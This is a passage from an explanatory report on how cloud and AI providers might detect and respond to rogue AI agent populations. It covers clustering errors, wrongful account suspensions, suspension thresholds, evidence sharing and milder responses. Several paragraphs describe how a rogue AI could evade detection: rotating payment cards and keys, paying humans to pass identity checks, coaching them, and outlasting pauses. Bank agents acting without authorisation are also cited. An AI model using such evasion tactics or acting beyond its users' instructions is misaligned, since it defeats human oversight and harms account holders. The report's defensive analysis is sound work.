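| Version of the change-address rule | Estimated false positives |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 13% (555,348 addresses) |
| Ignoring later payments from Satoshi Dice, a betting site that pays winnings back to the same address | 1% |
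| Also waiting a day before labelling an address | 0.28% |
| Also waiting a week | 0.17% (7,382 addresses) |

Even the version that waited a week produced a cluster of 1.6 million addresses, about 13% of all those on the ledger. The cluster wrongly combined separate businesses, including the currency exchange Mt. Gox, the wallet service Instawallet, the payment company BitPay and Silk Road, a market for illegal drugs. Anyone who relied on it would have attributed the drug market's payments to the exchange.

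When the researchers inspected some of the links by hand, they found two patterns behind the false merges. In one, a payer used the same change address twice. The second time, that address was no longer new, so if the shop had just created an address for the sale, the shop's address was the only new one and the rule assigned it to the payer. In the other, a payer sent change back to the address they had paid from, and later used that address to receive change from a different one. Again, the payee's new address could look like the payer's change.

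Under the random-graph model, 7,382 errors among millions of users would be too few to produce a giant cluster, but these errors weren't random. Exchanges and payment companies deal with thousands of customers, and the shared-input rule had already joined many of their addresses, so one false link could merge very large groups. The estimate also probably missed many errors, because the researchers' check would not have caught a mistake about an address that a shop used for one sale and never again.

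They prevented most of the false links by leaving the change address unlabelled in any payment that showed either pattern, and removed a few remaining ones by hand. The final version still labelled about 3.5 million change addresses.

The researchers identified the owners of 1,070 addresses by trading with known businesses, and clustering extended those labels to more than 1.8 million addresses. This is very useful when the clusters are right, but clustering would also have applied the label "Silk Road" to every BitPay customer whose address was in the 1.6-million-address cluster.

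Better prediction alone did not prevent the same failure later. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) used a machine-learning model that, at low false-positive rates, found twice as many change addresses as a vote among simpler rules. The researchers set a high threshold to exclude false positives, but when they merged all the predicted links, the clusters still collapsed into one another. They traced this to different users dealing with each other often. Limiting which groups the program could merge prevented large-scale collapse, and most of the clusters concerned still gained addresses.

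### The clustering evidence against Roman Sterlingov

In *United States v. Sterlingov*, a court had to decide how far to trust such clusters. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer (a service that hides where bitcoins came from). Their experts used Reactor, a program from the forensics company Chainalysis, to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog. According to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), Reactor combines the shared-input rule with behaviour patterns specific to particular services and with outside information such as leaked data and court documents. The failure of the 2013 change-address rule is therefore not direct evidence against Reactor.

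The defence called Chainalysis's Reactor software "junk science" and argued that nobody had peer-reviewed it or established its error rate. Fortune (2024) reports that the defence's expert, Jonelle Still, who worked for the rival company CipherTrace, described Chainalysis's attributions as "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees the industry.

On February 29, 2024, Judge Randolph Moss ruled that the jury could hear the evidence. He acknowledged that Reactor itself had no peer review and that Chainalysis had not compiled an error rate, but considered other evidence of its reliability sufficient. The checks on which he relied were of several kinds, as Money Laundering News explains:

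- An FBI analyst testified that when investigators subpoenaed exchanges, the records consistently agreed with Chainalysis's attributions.
- Undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog, which the analyst also traced by hand, gave the expected results.
- A cooperating defendant in confidence reviewed a set of clustered addresses, which gave an accuracy of 99.9146%.
- Competing software produced similar but slightly different clusters.

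The exchange records are probably the best of these checks, because an exchange knows which addresses are its own without relying on Chainalysis. They may still be more useful for checking clusters of exchange addresses than clusters of mixer addresses. Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence if both apply the shared-input rule, because both would make the same mistake on the same payment.

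If the 99.9146% figure held for all 900,000 Bitcoin Fog addresses, about 770 would be wrong. But false merges add addresses in blocks, so a near-perfect score on one set of addresses doesn't rule out that another cluster has absorbed a whole unrelated business. The prosecution's Chainalysis witness said the program was cautious and tended to leave addresses out, which would reduce this risk. An independent test on many services with known addresses would be much better evidence than the witness's assurance.

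The defence could not examine everything either. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a court passage giving the government's reasons for protecting the most detailed version of the rules. That version showed how Chainalysis weighs each behaviour and what would make it leave an address out, which the government said criminals could use to avoid detection. A cloud customer wrongly linked by secret rules would have the same difficulty challenging the link.

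A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 150 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*). The dispute over the clusters continued on appeal. *Roman Sterlingov*, a page campaigning for his pardon, says that Chainalysis filed a brief supporting the government, and that the analytics company ChainArgos filed one claiming that some trial evidence involved addresses outside Chainalysis's own Bitcoin Fog clusters. The appeals court upheld the conviction on September 25, 2026. *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026) reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable.

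The courts were not deciding whether clustering alone could convict someone. A correct cluster can show which Bitcoin addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog without showing who ran it. To show who ran it, prosecutors also had material found in Sterlingov's possession, online forum posts and an analysis of IP addresses. An investigator with only a cluster of cloud accounts would have weaker evidence.

### How to limit false merging

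A cloud host can give less weight to traits that many accounts share, or ignore them. If it ignored every trait found on more than 100 accounts, the gateway with 2,000 customers would create no links. But the host would also ignore a rogue population's private key if the population had used it on 500 accounts. A better limit would depend on how many unrelated customers have the trait, but the host may not know which customers are unrelated. Rare traits can also join unrelated accounts into a giant cluster if there are enough of these traits. If 50,000 rare traits each linked a different random pair of unrelated accounts, 100,000 accounts would average one false link each, which is the threshold for a giant cluster.

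Requiring two links between the same two accounts removes far more false links when the two indicators err independently than when their errors share a cause. Suppose each indicator wrongly links 2 pairs in 100,000. Among 5 billion pairs, one indicator alone produces 100,000 false links. If the errors are independent, both indicators wrongly link the same pair only 4 times in 10 billion, which leaves about two false links. If a popular installation guide causes the second match in half the cases where the first occurs, 50,000 remain.

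The rule also misses true links. If each indicator independently detects 60% of the pairs that share an operator, only 36% of those pairs will show both. A large population might still be connected through its other links, but if an operator had only two accounts, the host would fail to link them 64% of the time.

Hubs are accounts or traits with an unusually large number of links, such as a VPN address or a reseller's payment card. Removing them can quickly break up a false cluster that depends on them, but does almost nothing against scattered errors. In the random-graph example with 80,000 accounts in one cluster, the most connected account would probably have only about ten links, so a rule that removed accounts with more than 20 would remove none. Removing hubs could also hide a real population, because an account that paid for 500 rogue machines would be a hub. It makes more sense to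 set a hub aside, examine it, and see which accounts remain linked without it.

A host can also check merges against customers it already knows to be separate. Meiklejohn and colleagues recognised their giant cluster as false because it contained several businesses they had identified for themselves. A cloud host could choose a few thousand well-known, unrelated companies and refuse any merger that would put two of them in one cluster. This would stop many large false merges, but it wouldn't stop two groups of small customers from being falsely merged if neither contained a known company. It could also block a correct merger if one attacker had taken over accounts at two of the companies.

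Before acting on a cluster, investigators can check what connects each account to one they have independently confirmed as rogue, without counting membership of the cluster as evidence. In the case of the agency and the laboratory, they would find that 499 of the 500 accounts had no direct link to the one rogue account through the shared VPN address, though the laboratory's other 199 accounts would still share an operator with it.

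Reviewing all 80,000 accounts in the giant cluster this way would take one person decades, so investigators would first need to shorten the list by other methods. Reviewers who know an account came from a suspicious cluster may also read ordinary behaviour as sinister. Investigators could measure how often this happens by mixing in accounts from outside the cluster without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

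Some members of a real population would pass this review. An AI that changed its payment card every ten accounts and its login key at different times could leave a true chain in which the first and last accounts shared nothing. Investigators could connect those two accounts only by following the links between them, and would need to check each link separately.

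## Customers suspended by mistake

Cloud and AI companies have suspended innocent customers because of automated signals, and in several cases they later admitted the mistake. The companies were looking for fraud, hijacked accounts or breaches of their terms. Nobody has reported that any of these cases involved a suspected rogue AI population. The companies rarely explained which signals they had relied on, so customers had to guess the cause, and at least one prominent guess was wrong.

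### Google Cloud and the wind turbines

In June 2018, Google Cloud shut down the systems a business used to monitor hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. In an anonymous blog post quoted by Computer Business Review, the customer complained that Google gave no warning, but also mentioned a "barrage of emails" about suspicious activity, which presumably arrived shortly before the shutdown. Google wanted pictures of the payment card and of an identity document for the card holder, who was the chief financial officer. The customer understood that Google would delete the project if nobody replied within three days.

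Google's Brian Bender said that automated systems had identified "potential fraudulent account activity" and that the company suspended the account after human review. He said Google restored it in less than an hour. He apologised and promised to re-evaluate the data sources Google used to assess fraud, which comes close to admitting that the data had been misleading.

Human review did not prevent the mistake. If reviewers see only the signals that triggered the alert, their agreement adds little evidence, just as a second cloud host adds little by reporting the same common fingerprint. The card and identity document would have been new evidence, but Google asked for them only after it had suspended the customer.

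### Sixty accounts at Belo

On April 18, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine company whose app handles international transfers and prepaid cards. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, posted the notice online. As quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its Usage Policy, and that its team had reviewed them. Anthropic did not specify the signals or the rule.

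Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's first post, according to Mint. It was Molina who called the suspension a "false positive", and he qualified this with "apparently". Anthropic wrote in an email that it had investigated the appeal, and apologised for the inconvenience. The company presumably concluded that the suspension was wrong. Outsiders can't tell whether the signals came from one employee, from all 60 accounts or from software the accounts shared, so the case doesn't show that a framework match caused the suspension.

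The accounts all belonged to Belo and were correctly linked, which is why one wrong decision affected so many people. Suppose a provider wrongly flags 1% of accounts in a year and suspends every account in an organisation whenever it flags one. If the errors are independent, a company with 60 accounts has a 45% chance of losing them all within the year. Anthropic didn't disclose in its notice whether it applies such a rule.

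An anonymous Hacker News user, alpinisme, described a similar suspension the same month in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. According to the post, about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to emails suspending their accounts. Each email offered a form for a personal appeal, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for the cause. Colleagues realised that the whole organisation had been suspended only when they compared notes. Nobody has verified this story.

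### A Google account that looked like one of many

On November 28, 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. Google told him that someone appeared to have created or used the account alongside several others to break its rules, and that a bot might have created it (Faisal, 2026, *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*). Of the cases described here, this is the closest to the error an investigator might make when looking for a rogue population.

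Noah said the account was a secondary one, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). If Google's system had linked it to his main account, the link would have been correct and only the suspicion of abuse would have been wrong. Google has not said which other accounts it meant.

Noah at first blamed Antigravity, Google's coding app, which had required an identity check before he could use its models. Google disabled his account while he was trying to complete the check. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email by using Google's AI tools. Google restored the account within a day and denied that the suspension was connected to Antigravity. In a statement reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and a false positive from systems that look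 for hijacked or abused accounts.

Noah then offered another explanation, reported in ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026). He thought that activating a trial on the account, which had been inactive for some time, had triggered the fraud detection. This is plausible but remains his inference. Faisal writes that Google confirmed it, but Google mentioned only "anomalous signals" in its statement, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed only that automated security signals were responsible.

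That weekend another developer, Ed Andersen, complained in a post that a freeze on his Google Payments account had stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings. He didn't claim to have lost his whole Google account, though Sharma notes that this distinction disappeared as the post spread. If his description is right, the penalty passed from one service to the next because the services depended on each other, without any new evidence against him.

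### Suspensions triggered by agent frameworks

The most reliable account of an agent framework triggering suspensions dates from January 2026 and concerns OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode let people run Claude on a flat-rate subscription by sending headers that made its requests look like they came from Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. Users had an ordinary motive, which was to save money. VentureBeat reported that the top subscription cost $200 a month, and quoted a user who thought a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at metered rates.

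Anthropic tightened its checks against the disguise. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, acknowledged that some accounts had been automatically banned after triggering abuse filters, and said the company was reversing those bans. Anthropic had meant to block the tools but not to ban those customers. In his explanation, Shihipar did not say how many accounts Anthropic banned or whether all of them used OpenCode.

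This disguise came with a public program, as the stealth modes of Browser Use and Crawl4AI do, so it was not evidence that an AI was trying to hide.

Google suspended users of third-party tools too. In early 2026 a staff member posted in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, about bans "linked to third-party tool usage". The company was restoring all the affected accounts automatically. This is good evidence that third-party tools led to bans, since Google made the connection, but it doesn't show that Google misidentified the tools. Google may have identified the software correctly and then decided that a ban was too harsh.

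The extent of the bans is less certain. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said that OpenClaw users had lost access only to Antigravity. PiunikaWeb (2026) found people who disagreed, including one with an email saying that Google had disabled his entire account. The email cited a policy violation without mentioning OpenClaw, so he was inferring that OpenClaw was the cause. In November, Reddit users again blamed third-party frameworks for suspensions, according to TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’*. Google's denial in Noah's case is a reason to treat such explanations cautiously, although it covered only his account.

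Google rewrote Antigravity's terms after the November complaints. Sharma (2026) explains in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that the new terms let developers call Antigravity's framework from other frameworks. Under these terms, violations will affect only Antigravity access, and users can appeal. NDTV Profit points out that Google's broader policy on generative AI still allows it to restrict a user's Google account in some circumstances after repeated violations.

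Mentioning an agent framework by name can be enough to trigger a check for it. The software vendor MindStudio describes a billing bug in Claude Code, known by the file name "Hermes.md". It also describes a related finding that a mention of OpenClaw in a recent change to a project could lead to refused requests or extra charges. An Anthropic employee blamed the billing error on the company's detection of third-party frameworks and on the way Claude Code copied information about a project into the model's instructions. Anthropic offered refunds and a month's credit. These customers lost money and kept their accounts, but a similar error in a search for rogue agents could flag someone who had only written about a framework.

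### Banks that can't tell agents apart

US banks faced a closely related problem in October 2026. On October 22, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Scoop* that unvetted AI agents were accessing bank accounts. She told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password. In others, agents appeared to act without authorisation, for example by calling the bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder.

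According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that banks had trouble telling one agent from another, and telling agents that customers had authorised from agents that had gone rogue. "Rogue" here means acting beyond the customer's instructions, and the reports don't describe a population running on its own. A correct password is normally good evidence that the customer is behind a login, but an assistant uses the same password whether it is checking a balance as instructed or making a transfer the customer never wanted.

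White House adviser David Sacks thought most of the activity came from agents acting for customers, and objected to treating it as a cyberattack. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, although Axios' sources said the bank had begun blocking outside agents.

Most large banks responded by restricting outside agents in general. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report* cites Reuters' sources for this. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describes the differences between them:

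- JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that try to log in with a customer's credentials.
- Citigroup bars third-party agents from logging in or making transactions, but allows approved services to read account data.
- Charles Schwab blocks agents including Meta's Muse, and is developing connections that would let outside tools read balances without moving money.

A bank that blocks every agent doesn't have to work out which ones are harmless, and the customer can still use the account. But as a test for rogue agents, a complete block has a false-positive rate of 100%, because it stops every harmless agent. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by the major agents each week. That figure is small, and it counts attempts without separating authorised agents from others, so it can't show how many customers lost a useful service.

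### When appeals fail

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended an unknown number of accounts by mistake. Pingoru's copy of the company's status updates, *OpenAI incident* (2026), shows that OpenAI began investigating login problems at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged the incorrect suspensions at 15:19, when it was restoring access and dealing with the effects on subscriptions and credits.

Some customers said that appealing had made their position worse. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) claims that OpenAI issued a final rejection of an appeal made before it announced the problem, then restored everyone who had waited. OpenAI's support staff disputed part of this, saying that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it manually, so it may have had a separate cause. They also said they could not reverse a final decision or start a second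 review, which would be a serious problem for anyone rejected by mistake. When rvarella asked in *Account Deactivated* why appeals were failing after a recent bug, OpenAI support confirmed that the company had incorrectly deactivated some accounts and told customers still locked out to open a ticket.

More deactivations followed on June 25 and 26. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a customer suspected a fault in OpenAI's fraud detection, because the company had acknowledged a problem with those systems at about the same time. OpenAI later restored the account and admitted in an email that it had "incorrectly deactivated" it. The email supports the customer's claim of innocence but doesn't confirm that fraud detection was at fault.

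Publicity may also affect who gets an account back quickly. Molina credited Twitter for Belo's restoration, and Noah had millions of readers and a promise of help from a Google DeepMind employee. Sharma observes that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form. The cases that reach the press are therefore a poor guide to how long a typical mistake lasts or how often anyone corrects it.

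### What appeal figures can and can't measure

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a web page about the company's practices, that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The oldest figures in the table, from Anthropic (2025), cover the second half of 2024. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals | Overturned as a share of bans |
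|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or corrected a few large errors, such as the January bans.

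Anthropic may also have changed which types of ban it counts. For early 2025, it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy (Anthropic, 2025). For late 2025, it also listed its terms of service and its rules about which countries it serves (Anthropic, 2026). If it began counting bans under those rules only then, the earlier and later totals aren't fully comparable.

The 0.37% for early 2026 is a share of the accounts Anthropic banned. At best, it estimates the share of bans that were wrong, which is 100% minus the precision. It is not the false-positive rate, which would be a share of the innocent accounts Anthropic examined.

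Successful appeals probably undercount wrong bans. Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Some wrongly banned users may never see the email, may open another account instead, or may not think an appeal is worth the trouble. Appeals from innocent customers can also fail. If a company discovers a fault and restores thousands of accounts at once, as Google and OpenAI did, it may not count those restorations as successful appeals.

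The published figures can't show how many of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. The number would be 42,000 if the only mistakes were the bans Anthropic overturned, though some of those may have been second chances for people who had broken a rule. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as people who did, 10.6% of all bans, or about 1.2 million, would have been mistakes. That is probably much too high, because guilty users have less reason to appeal. One reseller with 20,000 fraudulent accounts could add 20,000 bans to the total without filing an appeal.

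We can't calculate a false-positive rate from either number without also knowing how many innocent accounts Anthropic examined. The table uses two invented totals.

| Assumed number of wrong bans | Rate if Anthropic examined 50 million innocent accounts | Rate if it examined 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | 0.084% | 0.0084% |
| 1.2 million | 2.4% | 0.24% |

All four rates are consistent with the published totals, but the highest is almost 300 times the lowest. Even the correct rate would not apply to a search for rogue agents, because Anthropic bans accounts for many different reasons.

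A provider could get a much better estimate by having staff investigate a random sample of its bans, including those nobody appealed, using evidence beyond the original signals. If 20 bans in a sample of 1,000 proved wrong, about 2% of all bans would be mistakes, or some 228,000 of the 11.4 million. The provider could then calculate the false-positive rate by dividing that number by the number of innocent accounts examined, which it could work out from its own records.

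## When acting on an uncertain link is justified

Some people argue that a provider should act on even a low probability that an account belongs to a rogue AI population, because a population that survived could do very great harm, while a customer suspended by mistake can get the account back. On this view, a provider should tolerate many wrongful suspensions to catch one rogue account.

Two scenarios in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) give reasons to take the harm seriously. In one, a swarm of fairly simple agents spread across cloud machines and consumer devices would be hard to eradicate because the agents copy themselves and adapt. In the other, a capable system has just escaped and still depends on computers that authorities can identify. If it depends on them only briefly, investigators who wait for certainty may miss their only chance to stop the system.

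Nobody has observed either scenario. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists incidents from 2026, including eight that began in evaluations, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It records a safe stop in only one of those eight. This is concerning, but none of these agents belonged to a population renting its own machines, so the incidents are a poor guide to how much damage such a population would do.

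### The threshold for a single account

Let p be the probability that an account is rogue, C the cost of suspending an innocent customer, and H the harm that a correct suspension averts. Suspending the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the customer may be innocent. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × H. Suspension is therefore the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

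p > C / (C + H)

If a wrongful suspension costs $10,000 and a correct one averts $1,000,000 of harm (both figures are invented), suspension is justified when the probability that the link is correct exceeds 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1%.

In the earlier example, the precision of 0.9% is slightly too low to justify suspending every flagged account. Suspending them would avert $450 million of harm but cost innocent customers about $500 million. If the test wrongly flagged 0.5% of innocent accounts instead of 1%, that cost would fall to $250 million and the suspensions would be worthwhile. The decision can therefore depend on a difference in the false-positive rate that few providers could measure.

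If it is uncertain whether any rogue population exists, a suspension must prevent more harm to be justified. At a 10% chance that one exists, a flagged account is only about 0.09% likely to be rogue, and a correct suspension would have to prevent about $11 million in harm to justify the risk of suspending a legitimate account.

The formula includes harm to everyone, but a provider may not consider all of it. A wrongful suspension mostly harms the customer, and the rogue agents' victims may have no connection with the provider. A provider could suspend too readily if it fears bad publicity, or wait too long if it fears losing customers.

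### How reversible a suspension is

Some suspensions are easy to reverse, but others last much longer. Google restored the energy company's systems in under an hour, and Belo got its accounts back within a day. In *WORD OF CAUTION*, an unconfirmed post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes testing OpenClaw through Google Cloud and losing access to the whole account on March 31, 2026. The account was still frozen when the customer wrote the post, and the customer couldn't use the backups because they were in the same account. The customer admits breaking Google's terms, so this was not a false positive, but an innocent customer whose account Google froze in the same way would also lose access to any backups stored there.

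Restoring an account also doesn't undo what happened while it was closed. If a hospital loses access to its laboratory results for a night, getting them back in the morning may be too late for a patient. The company may also have deleted data in the meantime, or the customer may have missed the email explaining how to appeal.

An average cost of $10,000 can hide such cases. If ten of the 49,995 innocent customers were hospitals that each suffered $20 million of harm, the average would rise to about $14,000 and the threshold to about 1.4%. A separate threshold for hospitals makes more sense. At $20 million against $1 million, it would be about 95%. A rogue AI could exploit this by claiming to be a hospital, so the provider would need to verify sensitive customers before an emergency.

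### How much harm one suspension averts

The weakest premise is that closing a rogue account averts a large harm. Suppose a population of 500 accounts would do $500 million of damage, an average of $1,000,000 per account. Closing one account may avert far less than that, because the rest of the population can open a replacement. If the replacement costs the population $2,500 in money and lost work, and nothing else changes, H is about $2,500 and the threshold rises from 1% to 80%.

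Mass suspensions can also do great harm. In June 2014, Microsoft obtained a court order giving it control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gives customers a fixed web name for a computer whose address keeps changing. Microsoft wanted to cut off two botnets, networks of hijacked computers, that used about 18,000 of No-IP's subdomains. It planned to let all other traffic through, but apparently lacked the capacity. According to the digital rights group EFF, nearly 5 million innocent subdomains stopped working, roughly 280 for each one the botnets used.

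EFF's account is critical, and its author was one of the people cut off. The security company Kaspersky estimated that the operation disrupted about a quarter of the advanced attack groups the company was tracking, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure Of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals & Innocents Alike*. eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* reports that No-IP had its domains back within three days. The harm was therefore brief, but it mostly affected people Microsoft had no complaint against.

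A search for rogue agents could wrongly flag accounts belonging to people who are investigating those agents. Suspending an account like Hugging Face's in July would have stopped the victim's own investigation of the attack. Hosts can also destroy evidence by deleting accounts. OpenAI recognised its connection to the attack partly from files preserved from the agents' staging account.

Defenders of the high-stakes argument can reply that providers should not act one account at a time. If closing any single account achieves little because the others survive, closing all of them together might achieve a great deal. The decision is then about the whole operation. Let q be the probability that the population exists, s the chance that the operation stops it, D the damage it would otherwise do, and K the cost to innocent customers. The operation is worthwhile when:

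q × s × D > K

Suppose q is 10%. One host acting alone would impose $500 million of costs on innocent customers and might have a 1% chance of stopping the population, so acting would be justified only if the damage at stake exceeded $500 billion. If five similar hosts acted at once, the cost would rise to $2.5 billion, but the chance of success might be 20%, which would lower the threshold to $125 billion. In this example, coordination makes the operation easier to justify even though it harms five times as many innocent people.

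The 20% is the least certain number. A test that catches 90% of 500 rogue accounts leaves 50. If those 50 double every week, they are back to 500 in just over three weeks, and they have good reason to avoid whatever exposed the others. For an even chance of catching all 500, the hosts would need a detection rate of about 99.86%, assuming they miss accounts independently. Success is more plausible if the population depends on something it can't quickly replace, such as one bank account or the only server holding its weights.

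Gruetzemacher also warns that the threat may return if authorities relax their measures before removing it completely. A weekend of suspensions followed by automatic restoration might therefore achieve little. But keeping everyone suspended until investigators are sure would make the suspensions much less reversible, and reversibility was one of the reasons for accepting weak evidence.

Someone who puts D at $100 trillion could justify the five-host operation with q as low as 1 in 8,000. Almost any unexplained cluster would then justify a mass suspension, including one created by popular software. Gruetzemacher, by contrast, wants responses to be proportional to the incident. He requires extremely high-confidence verification before authorities shut down infrastructure such as power, though he concedes that such verification may be impossible to get quickly. His framework doesn't cover how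 to detect and verify an incident, so it gives no threshold for how sure a host should be about a particular customer.

The two formulas also compare acting only with doing nothing. A provider usually has less drastic options, and even a very large D doesn't justify suspending accounts today if a day of closer observation would work nearly as well.

### Sharing a verdict or sharing the evidence

Providers that want to act together have to share information about the accounts they suspect. The simplest message is a verdict, such as "we suspended this customer for links to a rogue AI population". If the other providers act on it without checking, a customer can lose every account it has because of one company's mistake.

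Suppose a firm has accounts at five providers, and each provider independently has a 1% chance of wrongly suspending it in a year. If the providers share nothing, the chance that the firm loses all five accounts is 1 in 10 billion. If each provider copies the others' suspensions, the chance is 4.9%, and the expected number of accounts lost rises from 0.05 to about 0.25. The firm also loses its best protection against a mistaken suspension, which is keeping backups with another company.

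Suppose the first provider shares its evidence rather than just its verdict, and reports that the firm's machine has the same SSH host key as a machine used in an attack. A second provider can start a machine from the same public image, find the same key and dismiss the match. If it had received only the verdict, it could not make this check. It might copy the suspension and then mistake its own suspension for independent confirmation.

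Technology companies already share evidence in this way through Lantern, a programme that the Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs to combat online child sexual exploitation. Members exchange signals such as usernames and email addresses from accounts that broke their rules. The Tech Coalition's *Announcing Lantern* describes these signals as clues and "not definitive proof of abuse". The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, explains that members should review signals manually and confirm that an account broke their own policies before acting.

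Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* lists 26 enrolled companies and records actions against 102,082 accounts that year, excluding actions by the companies that first reported the signals. So manual review doesn't prevent action on a large scale. The total doesn't show how many of these actions were correct, and reviewing an account for child exploitation may be easier than working out whether an AI operates it.

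The rule also depends on members following it. BSR warned that members differed in capacity, so some might review signals less diligently than others. Some participants told BSR that signals often lacked the context needed to verify or trust them. In its report on 2024, the Tech Coalition still described this lack of context as a challenge for financial companies in a pilot scheme that lets them receive signals but not send any.

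A cloud host sharing evidence of a rogue population should include when it saw each indicator, how many of its other customers have it, and anything that counts against the link. If it later restores the customer's account, it should tell everyone who received the evidence. Sharing this much exposes more of a customer's private information than sharing only the host's conclusion, and the host that receives the evidence needs time to check it. In an emergency, the receiving host could briefly pause the linked account while it checks.

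### Responses short of suspension

A provider can choose among several responses, which differ in what they cost an innocent customer and in what the provider learns.

| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | What the provider may learn | What a rogue operator may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Some privacy | Destinations, timing and contact with other accounts | Nothing, if the host records from outside the machine |
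| Spending or network limits | Delays and failed jobs | Whether the customer asks for more or moves work elsewhere | A limit, which may look routine |
| Identity check | Time and personal documents | Who answers for the account | That the provider has doubts |
| Snapshot and pause | Lost service during the pause | Contents of disk and memory, and whether another account takes over | That the machine has stopped |
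| Suspension | Lost service until an appeal succeeds, and perhaps lost data | Little more, unless the provider keeps a copy | That the provider has acted |

Closer logging is often worth trying first. Suppose it costs the equivalent of $10 in staff time and lost privacy for each of the 50,445 flagged accounts, or about $500,000 in total. After a day, it clears 99% of the innocent accounts and mistakenly clears 10% of the rogue ones, leaving about 500 innocent accounts and 405 rogue ones. Suspending these would cost innocent customers $5 million and prevent $405 million of harm, ignoring harm done during that day. Logging first is therefore better than suspending everyone at once unless the day's delay does more than about $450 million of damage.

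This works only if the logs show something beyond the traits that triggered the flag.

Limiting an account's outbound bandwidth can reduce the harm while the provider investigates. At 10 megabits a second, a 500-gigabyte file of model weights takes more than four and a half days to leave a machine. A customer running a small shop's website might never notice the limit. One that sends out large video files would notice within minutes, but the provider could lift the limit after a phone call. The limit mainly hinders copying large files, since it would hardly affect an agent that only exchanges text with a hosted model.

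A snapshot preserves keys and session logs that a rogue agent might delete. Pausing the machine can also test the link. If another account picks up the machine's unfinished task within minutes, the two accounts are probably connected. But legitimate companies also set up spare machines to take over when one fails, so the takeover suggests a common operator without showing that the operator is rogue. The provider also needs rules about who may read the snapshot, since it may contain an innocent customer's medical or financial records.

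Gruetzemacher's mildest class of response to a hostile AI includes enhanced monitoring and targeted isolation. He would keep each step in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. For an account that is 99% likely to be innocent, it seems fairer to have the pause end by default at a fixed time instead, unless a named member of staff finds new evidence and extends it. A patient adversary could wait for the pause to end, so the provider might restore the machine but keep its network limits on.

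### What an identity check proves

An identity check can show that a real person holds a genuine document and, if it includes a live video call, that the person took part. It doesn't show who gives the agent its instructions, because a rogue AI could pay someone to open an account or persuade an acquaintance to lend their name.

Suppose 95% of innocent customers pass the check, and 60% of rogue accounts pass because the AI has found someone to help. Passing lowers the probability that a flagged account is rogue only from 0.9% to about 0.6%. Failing raises it to about 7%, because some 2,500 innocent customers would fail along with 180 rogue accounts. Those customers might have expired passports or object to sending one.

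The check is more useful for finding someone to question, because a person who has only lent a name does not control the agent. The provider could ask the account holder what the agent is for, who receives its results and how to stop it, and then ask them to stop it. An AI could coach its helper through this conversation. It could also let one agent stop while the rest continued, so a successful shutdown is fairly weak evidence on its own.

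Hiring people costs a rogue population money and creates witnesses. If one person registers forty accounts for it, their name links the accounts, though an agency's manager may also have registered accounts for forty clients. A helper may also decide to tell the provider who hired them, or at least how the instructions arrived.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

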